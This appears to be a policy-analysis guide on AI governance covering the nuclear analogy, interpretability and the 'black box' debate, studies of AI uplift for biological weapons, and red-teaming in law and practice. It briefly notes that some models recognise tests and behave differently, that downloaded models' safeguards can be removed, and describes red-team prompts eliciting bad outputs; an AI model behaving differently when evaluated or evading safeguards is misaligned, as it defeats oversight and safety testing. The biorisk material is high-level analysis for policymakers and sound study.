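Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a guide for governing AI, and people at OpenAI have called for a regulator on the same scale. Both examples come from AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay that rejects the idea. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is also mostly critical. It traces the comparison partly to a statement in which leading AI scientists called the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside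 pandemics and nuclear war. That statement was only about how serious the danger is, so a person can agree with it and still think the IAEA is a poor model.

Both technologies need scarce physical inputs, which Klyman and Piliero consider the one important similarity. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a leading AI model needs large numbers of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The AI Frontiers essay replies that chips are a weak and temporary bottleneck. Smugglers have reportedly taken many restricted chips to China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have, whereas nobody has found a substitute for uranium and plutonium.

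Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear material. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and an inspector who found them would still have to work out what they had been computing. Even the nuclear precedent is less clearly a success than it seemed. IAEA inspectors visit civil power plants and research reactors to check that nobody has moved material to a weapons programme. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes the agency's record as extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception and North Korea as a case where it found the violation but could not reverse it. The article counted Iran as a success "thus far", but two years later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

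Governments built the first nuclear bombs and still control them all, but Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models that companies built in 2023 and only two that governments built. An arms treaty binds states, so a similar treaty on AI would do little unless each state also passed laws to bind its own companies. A treaty could still cover companies' actions. Klyman and Piliero point out that the Outer Space Treaty already makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

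Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than experts feared. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, expected that eight more countries might have them by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Only China and, by most accounts, Israel did. This offers little reassurance about AI. Bombs spread slowly partly because other countries notice when someone moves reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border. But once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

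AI also has much greater civilian value than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can run power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero see no similar line between peaceful and dangerous AI, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The AI Frontiers essay adds that a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good it is. A country that gave up advanced AI would therefore lose far more than one that gave up the bomb.

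Because of these differences, the comparison's only good use is to support limits on who can train the largest models, for as long as training them takes huge numbers of chips. It gives almost no support to the hope of stopping the spread of models that anyone can already download.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, takes a more favourable view after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. The works cover four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. The first area includes, for example, the years when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one.

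Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ in most of the ways the critics describe, but argues that many uses of the comparison don't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence, and one group has adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries avoid racing to superintelligence because their rivals could attack the infrastructure they would need.

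The nuclear analogy also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Soviet spies also got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. One of the works reviewed concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety research in the belief that they can keep their lead secret.

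Finally, the nuclear comparison can widen the range of policies officials consider. Serious people in the 1940s discussed giving one international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. An official who knows this can propose something similar for computing power without seeming naive.

The warnings are the strongest part of this defence. Countries are likely to distrust a plan that freezes a rival's advantage, whatever the technology, so the lesson of the Baruch Plan probably applies to AI. The claim about wider options is harder to assess. Hatz included only works that use the nuclear case to give advice on AI, so the review was bound to draw mostly on people who found the comparison useful. Their proposals also can't show whether policymakers who hear the comparison consider more options or fewer. The AI Frontiers essay suggests fewer, because work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time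 away from standards bodies and existing regulators.

### What "black box" means

In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they can't. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post about a university event, separates two claims that people combine when they call AI a black box. The first is that nobody can look inside. Customers who use a model over the internet can't, but anyone who has the model's parameters can read every number in it. The second is that nobody fully understands what the numbers do, which is true even of the developers. Biologists are in a similar position with a worm that has only 302 neurons. They have had a complete diagram of its wiring since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

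Interpretability research tries to close this gap, and it has had some successes. On a Lawfare podcast, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson described finding that a model had learned to plan ahead when writing poetry, although nobody had told it to. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another example. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce studied why a small model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. They found strong activity in parts of the network associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly.

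These results explain particular behaviours, not a whole model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, researchers may find one route by which a model produces a behaviour and miss others. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token (a word or part of a word), but an agent may produce many thousands. Researchers may also find a mechanism without being able to control the behaviour. The review treats these as open problems, not permanent barriers.

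Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One aim is to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's internal activity. This has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the written reasoning gives less warning.

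### The claim that researchers had solved it

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the US President and the House of Lords that the black box was no longer a problem. Advocates of safety guidelines often mention it, the firm wrote, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It didn't specify which advancements. That December, Casado (2023), a partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, on behalf of open-source AI.

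The statement to the Senate shows why the claim was useful. Casado argued that open-source software is secure because thousands of people read each line of code and find the flaws. But an open-weight model consists mainly of numbers that no programmer wrote, and reading them doesn't reveal flaws as reading code does. SCL's *Who’s been regulating my AI?*, a commentary on the Lords inquiry, makes the same point about publishing a model's parameters. The analogy with software holds only if people can understand what they read, so Casado's argument worked only if the black box problem had been solved. He could have made the weaker argument that open release gives outside researchers the access they need to study the inside of a model, though access alone doesn't let them understand it.

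Researchers objected strongly. Nanda said almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, according to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site. When pressed, Casado later acknowledged that it wasn't true. About 15 other people had signed the letter to the President, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack admitted he "hadn't proofread" it and called the sentence "clearly incorrect", but said he didn't care much about the issue. As far as the site's writers know, nobody has corrected the record with either government.

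The same writers are careless with their own numbers. They claim that interpretability researchers have achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, then say they didn't calculate this figure but stand by it. The number adds nothing to their general point, which is right.

*EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) partly blamed Anthropic for promoting its interpretability results too enthusiastically. Commenters replied that Anthropic had always said much work remained, and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. The commenters have the better case, because a hopeful press release might explain why an investor thought researchers were making progress, but not why a firm told two governments that the researchers had finished. Still, Casper was right that a phrase such as "interpretable features for large models" can sound to an outsider as if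 the models are now interpretable.

Some official documents err in the opposite direction. A UK parliamentary committee wrote in *Governance of AI* that the basis for an AI system's recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". The evidence supports "unknown", and "unknowable" could discourage a government from funding research that might uncover that basis. Researchers who want that funding also have reasons to call AI systems black boxes. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government, calls interpretability the key to AI leadership in a heading and states below it that AI systems are currently black boxes.

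Opacity doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Amodei points out that opacity makes it hard to rule out harmful behaviour, but also hard to find definitive evidence that the risks are real. A brief could say, "Researchers can trace how AI models produce some of their answers, but they can't yet explain most of what a model does or use these methods to guarantee that it is safe." This is longer than calling models a "black box" or the problem "solved", but neither side could fairly call it false.

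### Testing an analogy

A reader can check most analogies in four steps:

1. Write down the exact conclusion that the speaker wants to draw.
2. Find out what made that conclusion true in the original case.
3. Look for evidence that AI has the same feature.
4. Try a different comparison and see what the first one left out.

The last step resembles the questions LawAI recommends, such as which other metaphors a speaker could have chosen and which features each hides.

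Aviation is a good analogy to test because people use it to support more than one conclusion. Suppose a witness tells a committee that AI companies should report accidents and near misses to independent investigators, as airlines do. This works in aviation for several reasons. A crash is hard to conceal, and flight recorders preserve what happened. (People call the recorder a "black box", a phrase that means nearly the opposite in AI.) Investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts, and American pilots who report their own mistakes through a confidential programme get some protection from penalties. Airlines can then fix the same fault in every aircraft of that type.

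AI has some of these features. Developers can keep logs of what an agent does, and outsiders used such logs to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in detail. Copies of a model are identical, so a lesson about one applies to all of them, though perhaps not to the next model. But an AI incident can stay hidden inside a company, as the early signs of that attack did at OpenAI. A reporting law would therefore need a clear list of reportable events and protection for people who report them. Hatz describes a proposal, based partly on aviation, for developers to decide in advance which events count. With those additions, the analogy supports the witness's conclusion.

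A witness might propose that regulators certify each AI model as safe before release, as they certify aircraft. Certification works in aviation because engineers understand why a wing holds or breaks, and because an aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. Researchers can't reliably explain why an AI model works or fails, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently. There may be good reasons to require tests before release, but the safety record of certified aircraft doesn't show that a certificate would be good evidence of an AI model's safety.

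Comparing AI with computer security, rather than aviation, shows that publishing an incident report can be risky. Investigators can publish the cause of a plane crash with little risk, because few readers could use the report to bring down another aircraft. A detailed report on how AI agents broke into a company could help the next attacker. In computer security, publishing flaws has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers, because software companies can fix them. LawAI warns that this may not hold for AI, because the weaknesses AI exploits can be social and much harder to fix. Investigators might therefore have to give regulators the full report and publish a shorter one.

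## Evidence on AI help with biological weapons

Researchers can't find out whether AI would help somebody make a biological weapon by watching someone try, and they keep some of what they know confidential. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists secrecy, bans on testing and weak evaluations as reasons why AI's real effect remains unclear. Researchers therefore study safer tasks, and policymakers have to judge how much they can learn from these about a real attack.

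### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. A figure for uplift is hard to interpret unless the reader knows who got the help, at which stage of the work, and what they would otherwise have used. A chatbot may help a history student a lot and a virologist hardly at all. Help with reading papers is also different from help with laboratory work. The comparison group needs to have a search engine, because an attacker without a chatbot would still have one.

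There was no such comparison in the MIT exercise that California legislators read about, in which students used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups of three or four students with no scientific training, who used GPT-4 and three other chatbots. The exercise shows what the students could find with a chatbot, but it doesn't measure uplift.

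Researchers use three kinds of test. Knowledge tests have questions with checkable answers, and usually compare a model working alone with human experts. In planning exercises, people write a plan and judges score it. In laboratory trials, people do harmless practical work that needs some of the skills used to make biological weapons. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on another, since someone can answer questions well but plan badly, or plan well but fail in the laboratory.

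### Two studies from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reports a planning exercise by the research organisation RAND. RAND formed 12 teams of three researchers, and each team played attackers in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is strong on only one of the two.

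Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, so if the chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans scored in the range RAND labelled satisfactory.

The exercise tested the chatbots' safeguards as well as their knowledge, because one of them refused many detailed questions. The teams also differed a great deal. RAND added three teams with other backgrounds, and the one highly experienced with chatbots got the best score, 5.24. But that team seems to have done well by reading academic papers carefully, and its plan did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

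OpenAI published its own study the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone, looking up the information needed for set steps in a single scenario. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI considered neither difference statistically significant. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out a flaw in the scoring, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for correct later ones.

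### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

Statisticians call a difference significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, but in ordinary English the word means large or important. A minister who reads "no significant difference" may conclude that AI made no difference worth worrying about, when the researchers only meant that they couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. How much such a null result can rule out depends largely on the size of the study.

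OpenAI's study had about 25 people in each group that it compared. Suppose that scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, which measures how much individuals differ. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of

σ × √(2/25) ≈ 0.28σ

By the usual standard, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and for that the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest effect that such a study reliably detects is therefore

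(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.28σ ≈ 0.79σ

This is a big effect. The average person with AI would have to outscore about 79% of the people without it. The same calculation gives the chance of detecting smaller effects:

| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance that a study with 25 people per group finds it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.79 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 94% |

If AI improved scores by half a standard deviation, more than half of such studies would miss it. Detecting that effect reliably would require about 63 people in each group.

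OpenAI also made its test stricter because it compared many outcomes, which raises the risk that one will look significant by chance. Walsh reports that the results would have been significant without this correction. The correction is standard practice, but while it reduces false alarms, it also makes the test miss more real effects. If a researcher made ten comparisons and set a threshold ten times stricter for each, a study with 25 people per group would reliably detect only effects above about 1.03 standard deviations. In most fields a false alarm is the worse mistake, but that is less obvious when a study tests whether a product helps people make weapons.

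RAND had even less data, since it compared four teams with eight. A 95% interval calculated from its published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the exercise can't show that the chatbots were useless. It does give some reason to think they wouldn't have made a typical team's plan workable, because even an extra 0.8 points would have left the average at 4.3 out of 9.

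### How people reported the evidence

RAND reported that it had found no statistically significant difference, and warned that it had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful. Its announcement, quoted by the news site DailyAI, was titled "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". In its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that existing models "are not capable of helping". Both statements generalize to all current AI from a result about the plans of 12 teams using two chatbots.

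OpenAI's milder wording had a similar problem. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". "At most" sets an upper limit, and researchers need an interval estimate of the effect to support one, since a null result alone isn't enough.

That January, an American commission on biotechnology and national security also concluded that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of somebody creating a bioweapon, because they offered nothing new beyond the internet. Commentators who thought the danger exaggerated welcomed RAND's result, and DailyAI wrote that it confirmed the view of Meta's Yann LeCun. But LeCun had stressed that the hard part was the laboratory work, which RAND's exercise did not cover.

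People who were worried had already made stronger claims on weaker evidence. The MIT researchers wrote in 2023 that the results of their exercise suggested chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". They had tested about a dozen students without a comparison group, and nobody had made anything. Two years later, the California staff still cited the exercise, although studies comparing chatbots with the internet were available.

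The same thing happened in September 2026, when Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying research. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the research as work that could have supported weapons development and notes that Anthropic blocked it voluntarily. The headline *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) presents the possibility as fact, although the article mentions only "attempts".

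### Tests on a computer

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes limited evidence from early controlled studies that AI helps people, and mixed evidence in the laboratory. But the effect now looks much larger on computer tasks.

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR article (2026) whose writer also co-wrote a later laboratory trial. Companies had relied on such knowledge tests to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that knew less than an expert couldn't replace one. The tests could no longer do this once models outscored the experts. But they didn't prove that the models were dangerous either, because they didn't involve novices using the models.

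*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people rather than models alone. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading AI models, and others had only the internet. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, where everyone had been given the key scientific paper, AI made no clear difference.

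The abstract describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the September review repeats the figure, but it is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still strong evidence of uplift, but the novices with AI failed more than four times in five, which a minister who heard only "four times more accurate" might not guess.

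The novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On one set, the novices averaged 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so these results don't show that a novice with a chatbot matches an expert with one. Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, which suggests people will get more out of the same models as they learn to use them.

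The evidence on trained scientists is similar. In a 2026 test by Anthropic with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the judges found none of the plans fully workable.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of practical work, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half of them to use leading models as well as the internet. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks, without a teacher or a written procedure. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off, and the assessors didn't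 know who had used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

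Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both groups succeeded less often than that. With so few successes, the trial was much less sensitive than planned. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

When the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers chose the pooling method after seeing how few people had finished, but they do suggest an upper limit on the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the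 trial, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as much as the data support.

Before they knew the outcome, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the group without AI would finish. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the null result. The trial also showed how novices do without AI. Experts had disagreed about this, and later trials can use the result as a baseline.

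The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Its co-author recommends a similar trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests companies run before each release. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with trained scientists, who can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Trained scientists are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research.

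### Safeguards before proof

Several developers added protections before anyone had shown that their models would help in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, but said it had not established that the model needed them. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials, which had found that AI notably helped people plan how to acquire a weapon, contributed to this decision. They also note that earlier studies of such help were often tiny, with as few as 8 to 10 people.

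Level 3 means that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude can help build a bioweapon, which a legislator could easily misread as proof that it can. Reading RAND's null result as proof that a chatbot can't help is the same mistake, because both readings treat an inconclusive result as conclusive.

The new protections include classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Engineers need months to build them, so METR's author advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed. Companies also need time to reduce false alarms, because a filter that blocks an attacker may also block a vaccine researcher. They can tighten safeguards after release only if they still control the model.

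Evidence conflicts on how well the safeguards work. The abstract of Zhang's study reports that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. But in the body of the paper, the figure is for people who gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who never ran into a safeguard or didn't mention it. Only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, so the study provides little evidence about Anthropic's newer protections. By contrast, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND report in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that the leading closed models frequently refused their questions, or a filter blocked them, especially when a task involved some risk. Such refusals and filters don't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

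### RAND's two titles

On 31 December 2025, RAND published an essay titled *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). The title looks like a complete reversal of RAND's January 2024 title, "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". An official who saw only the two titles might assume that RAND had repeated its experiment and got a different answer.

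The essay had different authors and a different method, and it tested newer models, although all three dated from 2024 and were no longer current when it came out. Brent and McKelvey held conversations with the models and judged whether the guidance on producing a live virus was accurate, rather than comparing teams with and without AI. They concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user. This is evidence about the quality of the instructions, but it does not measure uplift, because there was no comparison with using the internet and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory.

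Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down. They argue that safety assessments give false comfort because they rely on it too heavily. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They use such cases to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can explain much of this in words.

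We can't tell from one successful bomb-maker how many others tried and failed, and making explosives is different from making biological weapons. Mouton and colleagues had used an apparent counterexample, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attack failed. But they attributed the failure to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium, which a good adviser might improve.

### How much hands-on skill matters

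The dispute is partly about what counts as tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes physical skills, such as handling a pipette, from unwritten tricks that an expert could put into words, and from knowledge spread across a group of specialists. AI might do little for physical skills but help with the other two.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026, ranks skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think people wrongly group it with routine skills that high-school students learn for competitions. However, students usually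 have teachers, and the novices in the laboratory trial did not.

That trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI mastered one skill that experts had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups also rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Yet well over 90% of each group failed to complete the core tasks.

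In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed one of those tasks for SecureBio and RAND. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step had requested the correct materials, but only 12 finished the task, so most of them seemed to have failed during the practical work.

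The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, so 31 of the 48 who failed had made a wrong choice before the practical work began. The 12 who succeeded were thus 41% of the 29 with a workable approach, instead of 21%.

Some of the 31 would probably have failed anyway, and 17 people failed even though they chose correctly, so practical skill was still an obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, which is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current systems. SecureBio staff also co-wrote Zhang's study and the essay on tacit knowledge, so the three sources are not independent.

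### The sceptics' case

Peppin and colleagues make the fullest argument that the evidence doesn't justify the attention governments give to AI and biological weapons. They include academics and staff at Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and would have to comply with any new testing rules.

By late 2024 there were only a few studies of AI help with biological weapons, with small samples and often incomplete descriptions of their methods. Those that compared AI with the internet had not established that AI helped significantly more. Governments were nevertheless writing biological risk into their rules and testing programmes.

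Their second point is that information is only an early part of the work. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, has to produce and test the agent, and then has to release it effectively. Help with one stage may hardly change the chance of an attack if another stage remains just as difficult. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. History offers some support. RAND found 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. (RAND gives this share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017%.)

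Peppin and colleagues also doubt the danger from specialised AI tools for biology, because the tools' predictions often work less well outside simulations. They want researchers to study the whole chain from intention to harm, and governments to concentrate on models built for biology instead of on every general-purpose model.

Peppin and colleagues' argument about the whole chain is strong, and the gap between Zhang's results and the laboratory trial supports it. But their first argument proves less than they claim. If the studies were as small and poorly documented as Peppin and colleagues write, the results could not also show that chatbots do "not meaningfully increase the risk". They treat a null result as evidence of no effect, as RAND did in its announcement.

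*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of knowledge about dangerous subjects, responds to the point that attackers face barriers other than knowledge. Automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier over time, and some kinds of knowledge help people get around the other barriers. Knowledge may also lead an attacker to choose a more dangerous agent, raising the expected harm even if the chance of success stayed the same. These are reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but they don't show how much the overall risk has increased.

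General-purpose models may also weaken the case for concentrating on specialised tools, because they can increasingly operate those tools for untrained people. When Lee and colleagues tested seven models, many scored around 80% at choosing a suitable tool for a stated function. They did worse when the question described a realistic project, and few could run the tools reliably. Similarly, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute had improved at biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

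Nobody has measured how uplift in a laboratory changes the chance of an outbreak, but forecasters have estimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This suggests that they agree with the sceptics that much of the difficulty lies outside the laboratory tasks, but doubling the risk would still be very serious.

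### What to tell a minister

A minister needs the stages kept apart, with the age and strength of the evidence for each. In December 2026 a paragraph might read:

AI clearly helps untrained people with difficult biology problems on a computer. In a study of 57 novices, 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. We know much less about practical work. In the largest laboratory trial, in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. This makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of that time, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling. Today's models are better and make fewer of the same mistakes, but we know of no published trial of that size that has tested them, or of one that measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. No study covers a whole attack, so we can't say how much AI has changed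 the chance of one. Several companies have added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models meaningfully help novices, but people can remove the safeguards from models they download. We would revise this advice if a larger trial with current models found that people with AI completed the practical work several times as often.

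## Red-teaming and model evaluation in policy documents

A trial that finds no uplift doesn't prove that AI gives no help. Officials face the same difficulty when a developer reports that testers attacked its model and found nothing serious. Many laws and company policies now call for such attacks under the name "red-teaming". AI developers took the term from computer security specialists, who had taken it from the military.

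### From war games to chatbots

By the 1960s the US military had "red teams" that played the Soviet Union against a "blue" American side. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. In a war game, officers play the attackers and try to think as the enemy would. They succeed if they defeat the blue side's plan, which the planners then change.

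In computer security, the attackers in a red-team exercise are hired specialists who imitate a real intruder. They succeed if they get into a building or network that the owner has agreed to let them attack, and the owner uses their report to fix the weaknesses they found. Some specialists insist that the exercise is not an audit, because people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses.

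With language models, it is much less clear who the attackers are and what they are trying to do. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thousands of people signed up to test eight models. Participants could succeed just by typing prompts that got a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem confidently or reveal a fake credit card number. In other exercises the attackers have been scientists, crowd workers or other language models. The developer may respond by retraining the model or adding a filter, or may not say what it did.

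People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer counts as a failure, whereas an intruder either gets into a network or doesn't. The contest also tested only part of what can go wrong. CSET points out that hackers can steal a model or tamper with its training data, and typing prompts won't show whether the developer has protected against either.

### Three official descriptions

American discussions of red-teaming often start from the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which President Biden signed and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that this testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" perform it. Because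 of these qualifiers, a company could meet the definition without a controlled environment, a dedicated team or adversarial methods. The definition also allowed almost anything to count as a flaw, from discriminatory outputs to "limitations".

This vagueness mattered because the order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results. It also required NIST, the standards agency, to write guidelines for the tests.

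Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act doesn't define adversarial testing, although an annex gives red-teaming as an example. The purpose of the testing is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a provider that finds a serious problem and does nothing has not complied with the article. Providers that break these rules risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

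NIST published its voluntary guidance on generative AI under Biden's order in 2024, and the guidance stayed in place after the order was revoked. It calls red-teaming an evolving practice and sorts exercises mainly by who does the testing: members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI system. It warns that the quality of the results depends on the team's expertise, and advises organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

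When an official reads that a company "conducts red-teaming in line with government guidance," these three texts give little indication of what the company did. The European wording is the most useful because it requires documents, which a regulator can ask to see.

### What companies and researchers did

Feffer and colleagues found no shared practice behind the term "red-teaming". They studied six exercises, including the DEF CON contest and tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. Practice varied in its purpose, in what the testers attacked, in who the testers were, in how much time and access they had, and in what decisions the results informed.

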